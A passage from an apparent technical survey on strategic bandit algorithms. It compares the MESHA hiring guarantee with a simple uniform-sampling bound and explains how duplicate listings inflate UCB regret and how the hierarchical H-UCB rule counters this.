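The protection comes mainly from equal sampling and separate estimates, and the exclusion test probably adds little. The test uses coefficients fitted to the same interviews it is checking, which Kleine Buening and colleagues warned against. If scores are positive, an applicant who repeats the same false profile throughout a stage always passes.

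Li and Zhong proved that in equilibrium, the probability of hiring someone at least ζ worse than the best applicant falls exponentially with T, at a rate of about

Tζ² / (18Kd² log₂ T).

The MESHA paper describes the factor of d² log T as an inherent overhead of discouraging lies, but its explanation traces the factor to steps in its own analysis, and a simpler method avoids it. The platform could ignore the profiles, interview every applicant equally often and hire the one with the highest average. By a standard bound, this method's failure probability is at most K·exp(−Tζ²/(4K)), which doesn't depend on d or on how the applicants behave. With eight applicants, four features and ζ = 0.1, it needs about 21,000 interviews for a failure probability of 1%, while MESHA's theorem applies only from about 2.6 billion interviews.

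In Li and Zhong's simulations, MESHA nevertheless outperformed methods that ignore profiles, and its advantage grew with the number of applicants. The algorithm may therefore perform much better than guaranteed.

### Registering the same arm many times

An arm's owner can also gain influence without misstating the arm's quality. Upper confidence bound rules try every new arm repeatedly before dropping it, so an owner can get more trials by registering copies. Shin, Lee and Ok (2022) studied this tactic in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*.

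In this example, two restaurants have average ratings of 0.6 and 0.4, and the site ignores descriptions and uses the ordinary upper confidence bound rule. The table leaves out random fluctuations and shows what happens over 10,000 rounds if the weaker restaurant lists itself under several names.

| Listings of the weaker restaurant | Recommendations per listing | Total recommendations | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
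| 1 | 342 | 342 | 68 |
| 10 | 318 | 3,180 | 637 |
| 50 | 179 | 8,940 | 1,788 |

The site treats each listing as a separate unknown and has to learn fifty times that the food is mediocre.

Shin, Lee and Ok propose a hierarchical rule, H-UCB. The site first uses upper confidence bounds to choose an owner, based on the combined record of all that owner's listings, and then chooses among those listings. Copies of one restaurant earn the same ratings on average, so adding copies doesn't change the owner's combined average. The weaker restaurant gets about 342 recommendations whether it has one listing or fifty. An owner with several different restaurants does best to register only the strongest, if it knows which that is, because the others would lower the combined average.

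The rule works only if the site knows which listings belong to the same owner. If an owner can open fifty accounts under different names, the last row of the table applies again.
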